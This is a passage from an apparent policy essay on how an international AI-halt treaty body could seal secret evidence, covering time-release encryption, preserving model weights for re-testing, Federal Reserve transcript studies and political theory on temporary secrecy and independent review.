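This makes a puzzle a poor way to enforce a ten-year date. The government whose laboratory was the target of the interception would have the strongest motive to buy fast chips and read the memo early, and it could do so secretly. If nobody did the computing, the file would stay sealed. A very long puzzle might still be useful as a last resort if the treaty body collapsed or too many states lost their shares.

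### Timed-release networks

Newer services replace the long calculation with a group of organisations that release keys on schedule. The best known is drand, launched in 2019 by the League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations. Its computers jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. Since 2023, people have been able to encrypt a file so that one particular future value unlocks it. A file due to open in ten years would need the value that comes about 105 million after the current one.

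No one has to keep a separate key for each file, and no state has to agree to the opening when the date arrives. But enough of the network's operators could conspire to produce a future value early and open a file before its date. If the network shut down before that date, the file could never be opened. Treaty members could run their own network, with operators in rival countries, but it would have to last as long as the longest seal.

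Rivest-style time-lock puzzles and drand also depend on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. A state could copy a locked file today and unlock it later if such a computer is built. Shamir's method avoids this problem if the treaty body delivers the shares securely and encrypts the file with a method that resists quantum computers.

The treaty body could lock the intercepted memo twice, so that opening it required both a timed value and five of the seven shares. The states could not open it early, and a corrupt network could not open it alone. However, either a blocking group or a failed network could keep it closed. Timed release alone would make it hard to protect a source who was still in danger after ten years, because nobody can stop the value from appearing. With five-of-seven sharing, the people holding the shares could still decide to keep the memo closed.

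The biological test should not go into a timed-release system at all, because its release depends on events that a clock cannot detect.

### What a later re-test would need

Reviewers may want to repeat the biological test as well as read about it. For that, the treaty body would have to keep much more than a report:

| What to keep | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that training produced | Nobody can run the same model without them |
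| The software around the model, including its instructions, tools, safeguards and settings | The same weights can perform much better or worse with a different setup |
| The tasks, the scoring rules and details of how testers chose and trained the participants | A slightly different test may measure a different ability |
| Complete logs, including failed and abandoned runs | The original testers may have reported only the runs that looked dangerous |
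| The type and number of chips, their numerical precision and how many requests they handled together | Small rounding differences can change a model's answers |

The detail in the last row matters because server conditions can change a model's answers. In 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off. It produced 80 different answers because the server grouped requests differently between runs, which changed the order of the model's arithmetic. A later tester should therefore compare success rates over many runs rather than expect to reproduce a transcript word for word.

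A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive, so storage is not the main difficulty. But anyone who stole that drive could run the model that the treaty body had declared dangerous. The weights should therefore stay encrypted and offline, with the key split among several holders. A published cryptographic commitment to the weights would let a later tester confirm that nobody had substituted a weaker model since the halt. The treaty body would still have to check on the first day that the laboratory had handed over the right model.

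Old files can also become unreadable. In 1986 the BBC recorded a survey of British life on special laser discs, and by 2002 so few working players remained that researchers had to write software to imitate the original equipment. AI hardware changes faster, so the best time to repeat the test is during the first year, before the renewal vote, while the original chips and the people who understand them are still available.

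### Forged and missing evidence

All these tools can prove that a file is unchanged, but not that it was true or complete to begin with. If the intercepted memo was a forgery on the day of the order, it will still match its code ten years later, and so will a file that left out an analyst's objection. A commitment to the Foreign Office's public catalogue would not have exposed the colonial files at Hanslope Park, because those files were never in it.

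Missing records are somewhat easier to deal with than false ones. A laboratory's computers could calculate a code for each new test log from the log itself and the previous code. If someone later removed or replaced a log, the codes from that point on would no longer match, as long as an outsider held a recent code. This would not reveal a test run on another machine, or a doubt that an analyst mentioned only in conversation.

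The treaty could also require the developer, the testers and the intelligence service to each publish a code for whatever they gave the treaty body. If the developer submitted evidence that the test was flawed and the treaty body left it out of the file, the developer could later use the code to prove that the document existed before the halt. The developer would need a signed receipt to prove that the treaty body had received the document.

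## Does the prospect of later disclosure change how officials behave?

Sealing files until a set date could do some good long before anyone opens them. Officials who expect exposure may take more care over a secret decision, and a public that expects the evidence to be made public may accept more secrecy in the meantime. The evidence about officials is stronger than the evidence about the public, and the best of it comes from the US central bank. Its policymakers learned in 1993 that transcripts of their private meetings would be published after five years. They then arrived better prepared but challenged their chairman less often.

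### Oversight and winning wars

Voters usually can't tell whether their government is keeping a secret to protect an operation or to hide a blunder. Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, argues that retrospective oversight makes this less of a problem. The term covers institutions that reveal past secrets, such as information laws and legislative inquiries. If voters expect to learn about abuses and can punish the people responsible, they have less reason to withhold their support now.

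Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, studied three oversight institutions in democracies: information laws that apply to national security, legislatures with powers to investigate, and a free press. He used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each state a strength score and calculates its chance of winning a dispute as its own score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without it, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies.

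*Democracy Declassified* (2014) analyses the oversight of intelligence in major democracies from 1975 to 2005. According to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (Bell and Martinez Machain, 2018), the book found that states with retrospective oversight spent more on their armed forces and had more public support for military action. Both findings fit the idea that voters will support policies they can't yet inspect.

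Bell and Martinez Machain noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that these democracies could keep more secrets. They studied the question using data on private mobilisations, in which a state prepares its forces without announcing it. These measure secrecy much more directly than victories do. But a government's ability to hide troop movements also depends on its army and its enemy's spies, so even a clear link between oversight and secrecy would not show that voters had tolerated the secrecy because they expected disclosure.

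Countries with strong oversight also tend to be rich, with capable armies and powerful allies, which could help them win. Researchers can adjust for wealth and military strength more easily than for how well a government is run. Governments that expect an inquiry might also avoid fights they could lose. That would be a benefit of oversight, but it would come from caution rather than public trust.

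Oversight is hard to measure, too. Helga Hernes, who once led Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, noted in a review of Colaresi's book that such bodies mostly monitor surveillance of their own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy. Research described in The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) found that military oversight varied widely even among democracies with the same type of constitution, depending partly on how much the government controlled the bodies meant to oversee it.

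A state can also win a dispute that it entered for mistaken reasons. In 2003 the United States had a freedom of information law, congressional committees and a free press, but its leaders still went to war over weapons that did not exist. Its army defeated Iraq's within weeks, so researchers who count victories would probably record the invasion as a success.

Colaresi found that oversight brought the greatest benefit when combined with competitive elections, but a treaty body has no voters. American members of its council might fear a congressional inquiry, but Chinese members would have no comparable legislature or press to worry about. Most of the pressure on members would therefore have to come from the treaty's own disclosure rules. The council would also be a small group arguing over uncertain evidence, so a central bank committee is a closer comparison than a country at war.

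### The transcripts few people knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks, sets interest rates in the United States. Staff began taping the committee's meetings in the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing nearly verbatim transcripts, which they kept.

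Most members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned that transcripts of their past meetings had been kept only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years and later extended the policy to new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would stifle debate. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) quotes his fear that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

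Economists could therefore compare what many of the same people said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew the public would read them.

### Less open disagreement

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree. Greenspan normally proposed an interest rate, and the others then gave their views before a formal vote. Using meetings from 1989 to 1997, Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to speak against his proposal after 1993, even after controlling for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. As expected, they found that the new policy had no effect on formal votes, which had always been public.

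Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, published the raw counts from the same data, for 32 meetings on each side of the change. They included only members who had a vote at the time, who gave about 320 opinions in each period:

| Disagreement with Greenspan | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoken, by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
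| Formal votes, by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Formal votes, by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. But formal votes against Greenspan fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13, even though they had always been public. Meade and Stasavage's adjustments may account for that. Still, going by the raw counts, something else may also have reduced disagreement, such as Greenspan's growing authority.

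### More preparation and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Changes in the economy affect everybody in the room, but publication should affect newcomers most because they have more need to build a reputation. They used software that sorts words into topics and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members gave their views on the economy, usually prepared in advance. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal.

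After 1993, members used 53% more numbers when they discussed the economy. The increase was larger among newcomers, who also covered a wider range of topics than before. This looks like the result of more preparation.

The policy debate became more formal. Members spoke 30% more words but asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements, as if reading from scripts. Newcomers withdrew the most. Their questions fell by more than those of colleagues with twenty more years at the Fed, and the difference was about half the earlier average. They also kept closer to their colleagues' topics and used less of the language associated with dissent.

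To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether topics a member raised in the first part came up in what others said in the second. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, and the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, colleagues can pick up a topic without making a better decision.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate whether the recommendations themselves improved. Across 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, they also found less disagreement after 1993, especially among governors. But in their model, members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. Publication worked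 better overall and in recessions, though secrecy worked better during booms. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right.

The same researchers found that regional presidents became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. Members of a treaty council might likewise argue for what their own governments wanted if they expected people at home to read the transcript.

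If experts held back naive questions in an AI halt, they might miss a flaw in the biological test. To reduce this risk, every expert could write down a judgement of the memo and the test before the chair speaks, and these judgements could go in the sealed file. The experts would still have a reason to prepare, and they would record their opinions before they knew which way the group was leaning.

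### Moving the real debate

Greenspan also predicted that members would start settling matters in private conversations before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who joined the Fed as a governor in 1996, later described a very similar practice. Greenspan visited the governors individually before each meeting to explain his views. He later replaced these visits with a discussion at the governors' own meeting the day before, in which the regional presidents did not take part. Meyer found this discussion much livelier than the official meeting.

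Private talks among the governors could explain why spoken disagreement fell by 71% among them but only 29% among regional presidents. Swank and colleagues argue that moving discussion into private talks can be worse than ordinary secrecy, because fewer people join the discussion that counts. But Meyer arrived after the 1993 change, so his account can't show that private talks had been rarer before it. Hansen and colleagues also found stronger effects when they looked only at regional presidents, so talks among the governors can't be the whole explanation.

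The Bank of England used to record its rate-setting meetings to check the minutes and then erase the recordings, according to its *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*. In a 2014 review for the Bank, Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, warned that televising the meetings would encourage members to hold informal ones beforehand, and he preferred to keep part of the discussion off the record. Since March 2015 the Bank has transcribed only the second day of each meeting for publication, according to the London School of Economics. The Independent reported that the transcripts would be published after eight years.

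A treaty council could copy this by talking freely on one day and recording its reasons on the next, but the written record might then omit serious doubts that members raised but were talked out of. Requiring members to write down their judgements before the discussion would preserve some of those doubts.

### Records that nobody writes

Officials can also prevent later disclosure by not keeping records. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app. Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had set some of the messages to delete themselves after a week. The public found out because he had added a journalist to the group by mistake. Waltz may have been trying to protect the messages from foreign spies rather than hide them from historians, but they would have been just as hard to recover.

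Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his memoirs. He thought such laws made people careful about what they put in writing. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied the act's effect on central government in a 2010 book and found little evidence that it had done so. Their finding is only mildly reassuring, because people who avoid keeping records leave researchers little to find.

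Records can be thin because busy people often prefer a conversation to a memo, as well as because officials fear disclosure. The Butler review criticised how informally Blair's government made decisions about Iraq, and those decisions came before the public could use the Freedom of Information Act in 2005.

Reviewers of an AI halt could refuse to consider any justification missing from the original file. Officials who wanted to defend the halt would then have to write down their reasons at the time. They would still have no incentive to record their doubts, so the treaty should let any expert or analyst send a written objection directly to the standing panel of reviewers.

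### Officials who will have left

The Fed's five-year delay was short enough for many members to expect consequences. Greenspan was still chairman when the 1994 transcripts came out. Hansen and colleagues think disclosure after a delay of this length affects members mainly because they care what future employers and other experts will think of them. The effect should therefore be weaker for people with established reputations.

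In a treaty body, a young analyst would probably worry more about later disclosure than a director-general in the last job before retirement, who has much more power over the halt. By the time the intercepted memo became public after ten years, most of the council might have left office. Some would still care about their place in history, but nobody could dismiss them.

The reviewers' report in month eleven would reach most officials while they were still in office, so it would probably do more than later disclosure to make them careful. In *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (Good Authority, 2014), the political scientist Tobias Gibson recommends Colaresi's book but thinks Congress should examine secret actions when they happen, not afterwards. He also warns that adding overseers can backfire, because each may leave the work to the others. For an AI halt, this is a reason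 to give one panel a clear duty to report instead of inviting every member state to hold its own inquiry.

### Would people accept more secrecy?

Colaresi's findings on public support come from comparing countries, so they can't show how a promise of disclosure changes one person's opinion. A 2014 experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues, political scientists in Sweden, comes closer. Participants read short descriptions of decisions about schools. Openness could make people more willing to accept how a decision had been made, but decision-makers who met behind closed doors could also gain acceptance by carefully explaining themselves afterwards. Full openness did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

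This is a reason for a treaty body to explain a halt as fully as it can on the first day. It is much weaker evidence for promising to open the records at a distant date. The participants read an explanation, whereas the public in an AI halt might get only a promise of one. Outsiders could also check very little about an intercepted memo, while parents can check some of what a school tells them.

Researchers could test the effect of delay directly, at fairly low cost, by describing the invented halt to several thousand people. They could tell some that the evidence would stay secret indefinitely, others that the memo would be made public in ten years, and others that independent reviewers would report before the vote on renewal. Half of each group could also read about the missed deadlines for the Kennedy files. The survey should include people in countries whose governments would have received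 no briefing, since they would have to rely most on the promise. Even a large rise in acceptance would not show that the secrecy was justified, because a promise can reassure people whether or not anyone intends to keep it.

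## Does a promise of later disclosure make present secrecy acceptable?

Political theorists have argued for decades about whether a promise to publish evidence later justifies keeping it secret now, nearly always with one state and its own citizens in mind. A survey couldn't settle this, because it would show how many people would accept the secrecy, not whether they should. The argument for accepting temporary secrecy is fairly strong within a single state. It is weaker for an international halt, because most of the people living under the halt would have had no say in choosing the council, and some of the evidence might never be published.

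### The argument for yes

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some decisions would fail, or cause serious harm, if officials had to publish all their evidence at once.
2. The people such a decision affects could reasonably accept a public rule that lets officials keep the evidence secret for a time.
3. When the evidence comes out, those people regain the power to judge the decision and hold officials responsible for it.
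4. Officials will probably release the evidence as promised.
5. Therefore, secrecy under the rule is acceptable until the release date.

Few people dispute the first premise. Police can't infiltrate a gang if they announce where they are sending undercover officers. The premise also applies to the memo and the biological test in the invented halt. But it applies only to the evidence, because the order itself has to be public. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them", but a laboratory can obey an order to stop training without reading the memo behind it.

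People do sometimes agree not to know things, so the second premise is less strange than it sounds. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to keep birthday party plans secret from them. The friend then has a right to hide a letter about the party, and the person who asked has a duty not to read it. Voters who support a secrecy law do something similar, although they know much less about what they are agreeing to.

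A release date matters because of the third premise. Without a release date, people would have accepted a rule and never found out how officials used it. Evidence about past promises, from the Kennedy files and the 9/11 Commission's papers, suggests that the fourth premise is often false for the most sensitive records. That premise is more believable if someone other than the secret-keeper controls the release date.

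### Thompson on publicity about secrets

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, defended a version of the first two premises in his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy". He thought secrecy was a problem for democracy because people can't consent to policies they don't know about, and to hold officials accountable they "must know what officials are doing and why". But some policies that citizens would support can't work if they are made public, so Thompson claimed that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it.

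He did not specify which values he meant. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), also by Mokrosinska, suggests that he was relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to the secret if they had the chance. Officials can't test this by asking the public, because describing a particular secret would give it away. Thompson compared the difficulty to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

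Thompson's solution was "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". The first-order secret is the document. Second-order publicity means officials admit they are hiding something, give their reasons in general terms, and explain how they decided. In a 1996 book with Amy Gutmann, he added that citizens should be able to debate whether the secrecy is necessary.

In the hypothetical halt, the treaty body would have to announce on the first day that the memo and the test exist, explain why it was withholding each one, and name the officials who had approved the withholding. Governments would need to have published and debated the secrecy rules before any halt. The White House failed to meet this standard in August 2026, when it withheld its unclassified rules for reviewing AI models.

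Thompson conceded that, under his solution, people who judge a general policy can miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. Most governments might agree to let a treaty body withhold intercepted documents, and still be appalled to learn that it had stopped AI training worldwide because of one unsigned memo. Later disclosure could partly make up for this by letting people who had judged the rule in advance also judge how it was used.

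### Secrets that nobody knows exist

Second-order publicity is possible only if officials admit that they have a secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and have some idea what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can question or influence what they do with it. Many secrets fall in between, and their depth depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they find out.

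Pozen thinks early disclosure matters more because outsiders can still affect the decision. If the CIA secretly plotted to kill a foreign prime minister and the public learned of it just after the assassination, he would still call the plot a deep secret. He regards delayed disclosure as second best in theory, though sometimes the best option in practice. An AI halt differs from an assassination because members decide again at each renewal. Test scores published in month nine could still influence the next vote, but a memo published after ten years would probably be too late to influence anything.

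Pozen conditionally endorses something close to the view that a promise of later disclosure makes present secrecy acceptable. If the public expressly authorises officials to keep certain secrets, and the officials apply that authority faithfully and face a review afterwards, he calls the arrangement "a victory for democracy".

But a public rule may give people less warning than it seems to. Americans knew during the Second World War that their government would keep military plans secret. Hardly any of them could have guessed that it was building an atomic bomb or, in another of Pozen's examples, running radiation experiments on people. Anyone who accepted an AI treaty's secrecy rule would expect some of the evidence to come from intercepted messages, but probably not from a dangerous model that an intelligence agency had secretly trained to see what it could do. Their acceptance of the rule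 wouldn't cover that, so reviewers should be free to report that a state had obtained evidence in a way the treaty's members could not have foreseen, even if they couldn't describe the method.

Under an AI treaty, the decision hidden most completely would probably be a decision not to order a halt. A promise of later disclosure can't make that secrecy acceptable to the public, because the public never hears the promise. The treaty body could instead publish the number of files it sealed each year, including those from votes against a halt. A spy would learn very little from this number, unless the council could have been discussing only one or two models, and journalists and legislators would have something to ask about.

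### Why necessity may not be enough

Officials usually defend secrecy as necessary. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) argues that necessity can never give a government the authority to keep a secret, even one that does a lot of good.

Mokrosinska begins with the idea of weighing harms against benefits. Citizens' right to hold officials to account rests on their equality and their right to govern themselves. If these are real rights, officials can't set them aside whenever the benefits look large enough. Many philosophers who believe in such rights make an exception once the harm from respecting them passes some threshold. Mokrosinska thinks this exception destroys the right, because the state sets the threshold and each new threat gives the state a reason to lower it. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, for example, the French government used its emergency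 powers to search the homes of climate activists and put some of them under house arrest.

She also worries that an exception changes how officials think. Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, whose work she builds on, use the example of torture. Once a rule permits it in an emergency, officials will start to consider it as one option among others, even when they eventually reject it.

She thinks that putting the exception into law doesn't solve the problem. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet imagines a government that has listed every emergency in which it may suspend the law. If an unlisted emergency arises, the government can claim that the emergency is serious enough to justify suspending the list as well.

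Mokrosinska accepts that a necessary secret can still be "vindicated", a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. This happens if people look back and, all things considered, don't regret what officials did, even though it was wrong. But officials need authority before they act, and later vindication can't provide it, which is a serious objection to relying on later disclosure. Suppose the file on the invented halt opens after ten years, and the memo was genuine and the test was sound. People might be glad that the treaty body had acted, but this would not show that it had been entitled to act on secret evidence.

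Her objection to thresholds probably goes too far. In many countries, police can search a home with a judge's warrant, and people still have a meaningful right to privacy at home. The exception stays fairly narrow because the police don't decide when it applies. An AI treaty could likewise let someone outside the council decide whether evidence met the conditions for secrecy.

Mokrosinska also defends secrecy on a different ground, which philosophers call content-independent authority. People generally have a duty to follow a law because the right body passed it in the right way, whether or not they agree with it. She argues that if people don't need to approve of a policy's details for it to be legitimate, they don't need to know them either, because they authorise the procedure rather than the details. The policy must still respect basic rights and remain open to oversight, and people must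 know that the secret exists. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would fail this last condition.

On this account, a release date only helps people check later whether the treaty body stayed within its limits, and does not contribute to the body's authority. Mokrosinska says much the same about Thompson's second-order publicity, which she thinks helps with accountability but isn't needed for authority.

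This defence works well for choosing which side of the road to drive on, because either rule will do if everyone follows it. An AI halt is partly like this, since each state may be willing to stop only if the others do. But a capability-triggered halt also depends on a fact about a model, so if the test was badly wrong, the body might have had no power to order the halt. Even if people have authorised the procedure, somebody independent has to examine the evidence, because it determines whether the body followed that procedure.

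### Overseers who depend on the secret-keepers

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that independent overseers can do this job. Sagar (2013), in *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"*, a short article about his book, considers whether a court or an expert panel could settle disputes between the US president and Congress over secret information. He gives three reasons for doubt:

- Outsiders don't know enough about the wider political situation to tell whether a president is hiding wrongdoing or protecting a delicate negotiation.
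- Nobody can weigh the risk of a leak against the value of public participation objectively, so the result depends on which the judge cares about more.
- Politicians will be tempted to take control of the panel, and citizens can't tell whether they have succeeded if the panel works in secret.

Sagar wrote this before Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. The public then learned that a secret court had approved them, and critics began to question the court as well as the agency.

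Overseers also depend on the government for their information. A review of Sagar's book in the Claremont Review of Books quotes him on the executive's "stranglehold over the flow of national security information". It also describes a 1980 case in which the CIA refused to reveal what it had paid private lawyers. The agency argued that an enemy analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from a large legal bill. This argument seems far-fetched, but the judge ruled for the CIA because he thought a court without expertise should give substantial weight to what the agency said.

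Manosevitz, in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review published by the CIA, notes that Sagar thinks Congress investigates well once a leak or a whistleblower has exposed a problem. Its main weakness is finding problems to investigate. Reviewers of an AI halt could start more easily, because everyone would know about the order and the treaty could require a review of every halt, but they would still need the intercepting state to show them the memo.

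*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes several ways to make overseers more independent. Opposition politicians can sit on oversight committees, and in Germany the majority and minority parties take turns chairing them. Legislatures can give the committees power to demand documents. A small committee can also be allowed to pass what it learns to a larger one, which gives its members a reason to behave responsibly.

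Later disclosure adds another check. A panel captured by a government could mislead the public about the invented halt for ten years, but after that anyone could compare its report with the memo. Reviewers who expected this would have more reason to be honest. This is a good argument for combining review with a sealed file, although it doesn't apply to evidence that stays secret forever.

Sagar's first doubt is less worrying for an AI halt, because whether a test was well designed is a much narrower question than whether a president has a good reason to keep something from Congress. The second is still a problem, because equally honest reviewers could disagree about how much risk to a source would justify hiding the memo. Reviewers should publish any dissent, so that readers know when the judgment depended on the reviewers' values.

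Sagar thinks leaks check the executive more effectively than courts or legislatures do, but he is uneasy about them because nobody elected the leakers. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he would excuse a leak only if it revealed real wrongdoing, rested on clear evidence and did no disproportionate harm to security. The leaker should also use the least drastic means available and give their name. A prompt review would make these conditions harder for a leaker to meet. An analyst who thought the memo was a forgery could tell the reviewers before the renewal vote. If the only remedy were a file that opened in ten years, the analyst would have a much better case for going to a newspaper.

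### People who cannot withdraw their consent

Someone who accepts a secrecy rule should be able to reject it if officials abuse it. With delayed disclosure, people find out about the abuse only after it has harmed them. An engineer who loses her job in the first month of a halt can't usefully withdraw her consent ten years later, and a patient who dies waiting for a delayed medicine can't withdraw it at all. Many of the people who later judge the decision will have lost nothing because of it. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* concedes that disclosure after the event lets citizens find wrongdoing and blame the people responsible, but says it "offers little opportunity to take remedial measures".

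The best reply is that open decisions also cause irreversible harm. If the treaty body had published everything on the first day, the engineer would still have lost her job. Democracies don't give each person a veto over policies that harm them. If there were no halt, people might die in an epidemic, and they couldn't withdraw their consent either.

Secrecy prevents the engineer from challenging the evidence while the halt is still in force. She might have recognised that older, harmless models also passed the biological test. This is a strong reason to keep each term short and to publish the scores before every vote. People who changed their minds about the rule could then at least try to prevent its renewal for another twelve months.

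Where compensation can't make up for a loss, the treaty body should require stronger evidence before deciding. This standard would be reasonable for an attack on a data centre, which could kill people. It would be harder to apply to the halt, because waiting for stronger evidence could also lead to deaths.

### Foreign publics

Thompson, Pozen, Mokrosinska and Sagar all write mainly about governments that answer to the people they are keeping secrets from. Mokrosinska compares a government to a stockbroker who manages a client's money. The stockbroker can make decisions without consulting the client, but if she ruins him, she can't tell him that her decisions were her private business. People in Brazil or India would not be the clients of the American and Chinese members of the treaty council. When the file opened, they could learn that the council had made a terrible mistake, but they couldn't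 vote anyone out, so the third premise would be only half true for them. Colaresi's findings about oversight and public support depend on elections, so they don't help much here either.

When a democracy freely joins the treaty, its citizens can reasonably be taken to have accepted the secrecy rules. If Brazil's elected legislature had debated and ratified those rules, for example, Brazilians would have accepted them in much the same way as they accept the rest of their country's foreign policy. This reasoning doesn't work for people who can't vote their governments out, including the Chinese public, or for countries that stayed out of the treaty but lost access to new AI models anyway. A small country might also have joined only because it feared losing its supply of chips.

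Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that global institutions need the continuing consent of democratic states to be legitimate, but that this consent is not sufficient. They also wanted institutions to give outside groups the information they need to challenge what the institutions do. An AI treaty body that relied on secret evidence would have trouble meeting this second condition in the cases where people most wanted to challenge it.

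As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out, a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Defenders of secrecy therefore can't establish consent by arguing that foreign publics would accept the rule if asked, though the argument could still help show that the rule is reasonable. Whether it is reasonable for Brazilians depends on whether they can expect the council to take their interests seriously.

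They would have more reason to expect this if the halt applied equally to everyone. The United States and China have most of the world's largest AI developers, so a halt on all large training runs would be expensive for the countries that ordered it, and the council would have less reason to invent a danger. If it stopped only one Indian laboratory on the basis of a secret memo, Indians would have good reason to suspect that it was protecting American and Chinese companies. Equal treatment does not replace a vote, but it makes a secret decision much easier to accept.

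The treaty could also let states outside the council choose some of the reviewers. Citizens of those states would then have an indirect connection to someone who had read the evidence, roughly as voters do when a legislative committee reads secret files on their behalf.

### When states distrust the reviewers

Germany's practice of sharing the chair of an oversight committee between rival parties works partly because the parties live under the same constitution and may swap places after the next election. Neither condition holds between the United States and China. Their rivalry could still be useful, because if an American and a Chinese reviewer both read the file and agreed that the test was sound, outsiders would have more reason to believe them than to believe either one alone.

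This would not reassure everyone, because rivals sometimes want the same thing. Both countries might be pleased to see a French or Indian competitor fall behind. The panel should therefore include reviewers from states that the halt would hurt.

Access is a harder problem, because an American agency probably wouldn't let a Chinese reviewer read a memo it had intercepted from a Chinese laboratory. If only the American reviewer had read the memo, the other reviewers would be endorsing a summary of it. The panel should report who read what. If only the accusing country's reviewers could check a finding, readers should give it little more weight than the original accusation.

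### Can independent review replace public disclosure?

The argument that later disclosure makes present secrecy acceptable doesn't apply to evidence that will never be released, because nobody regains the power to judge it. The transcript of the biological test might never be released. Any defence of keeping it secret permanently has to rely on something else, most plausibly independent review.

For technical evidence, review can do much of what publication would do. Very few people could tell from the transcript whether the model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, so most would have to rely on experts even if the treaty body published it in full. Without publication, they would lose the freedom to choose which experts to believe. The treaty could restore some of that freedom by letting each member state, and the company that developed the model, nominate a vetted scientist to read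 the transcript. Each extra reader would increase the risk of a leak, so the number of readers would have to be limited.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the evidence. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that disclosure alone often fails to produce the benefits its supporters expect, and that people also need ways to interpret information and challenge unjustified secrets. A good review could do more to expose a flawed test than thousands of pages of published logs that nobody has time to read.

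But Bruno also thinks openness has value apart from its results. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason when he describes the work of government as the citizens' own "business conducted in their name". Reviewers can tell people that a halt was justified, but people who have to take their word for it can't judge the decision themselves. If the file is never opened, nobody can check whether the reviewers were careless or dishonest.

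Review is therefore a reasonable substitute for publishing the transcript if the public can see the test method, the overall scores and the reviewers' reasoning, but not if everything important is secret. In an emergency, the treaty body might have to order a first halt based on evidence that could never be published in any form. The treaty could still require it to produce some evidence that outsiders could check before renewing the halt, such as results from a similar test using harmless microbes. That test might be less convincing, because a model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

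### What each side would accept

Defenders and critics of temporary secrecy could agree on a good deal of the treaty:

| Issue | What a defender would accept | What a critic would also want |
|---|---|---|
| The secrecy rule | A public rule that members adopt before any halt | An outsider who decides whether the evidence meets the conditions for secrecy |
| Review | A panel that reads the file and reports before the renewal vote | Reviewers from states that lose by the halt, and a public note of what each one read |
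| Release | A fixed date that only an outsider can extend | A penalty for missing the date, such as barring the council from relying on that evidence again |
| Evidence too dangerous to publish | Review by vetted experts | Some evidence that outsiders can check before any renewal |
| Foreign publics | Ratification by their governments | A role in choosing reviewers for states outside the council |

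A defender could probably accept most of the right-hand column, though intelligence agencies might then share less evidence. Even then, the two sides would disagree about people who had never accepted the rule, directly or through an elected government. A defender would say that a reasonable rule can bind such people when the danger is global and their own government can't protect them. A critic would say that the treaty body's action might be excusable, but that it had no authority over them. The disagreement could matter a great deal if their government decided to resume training.

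They would also disagree about a broken promise. Suppose the treaty body sincerely expects to release the memo in ten years, but a later council finds a way to keep it secret. A defender could say the original secrecy was acceptable because release was likely at the time. A critic would reply that people gave up their chance to challenge the halt in return for evidence they never received, and that the original officials' good intentions don't make up for it.
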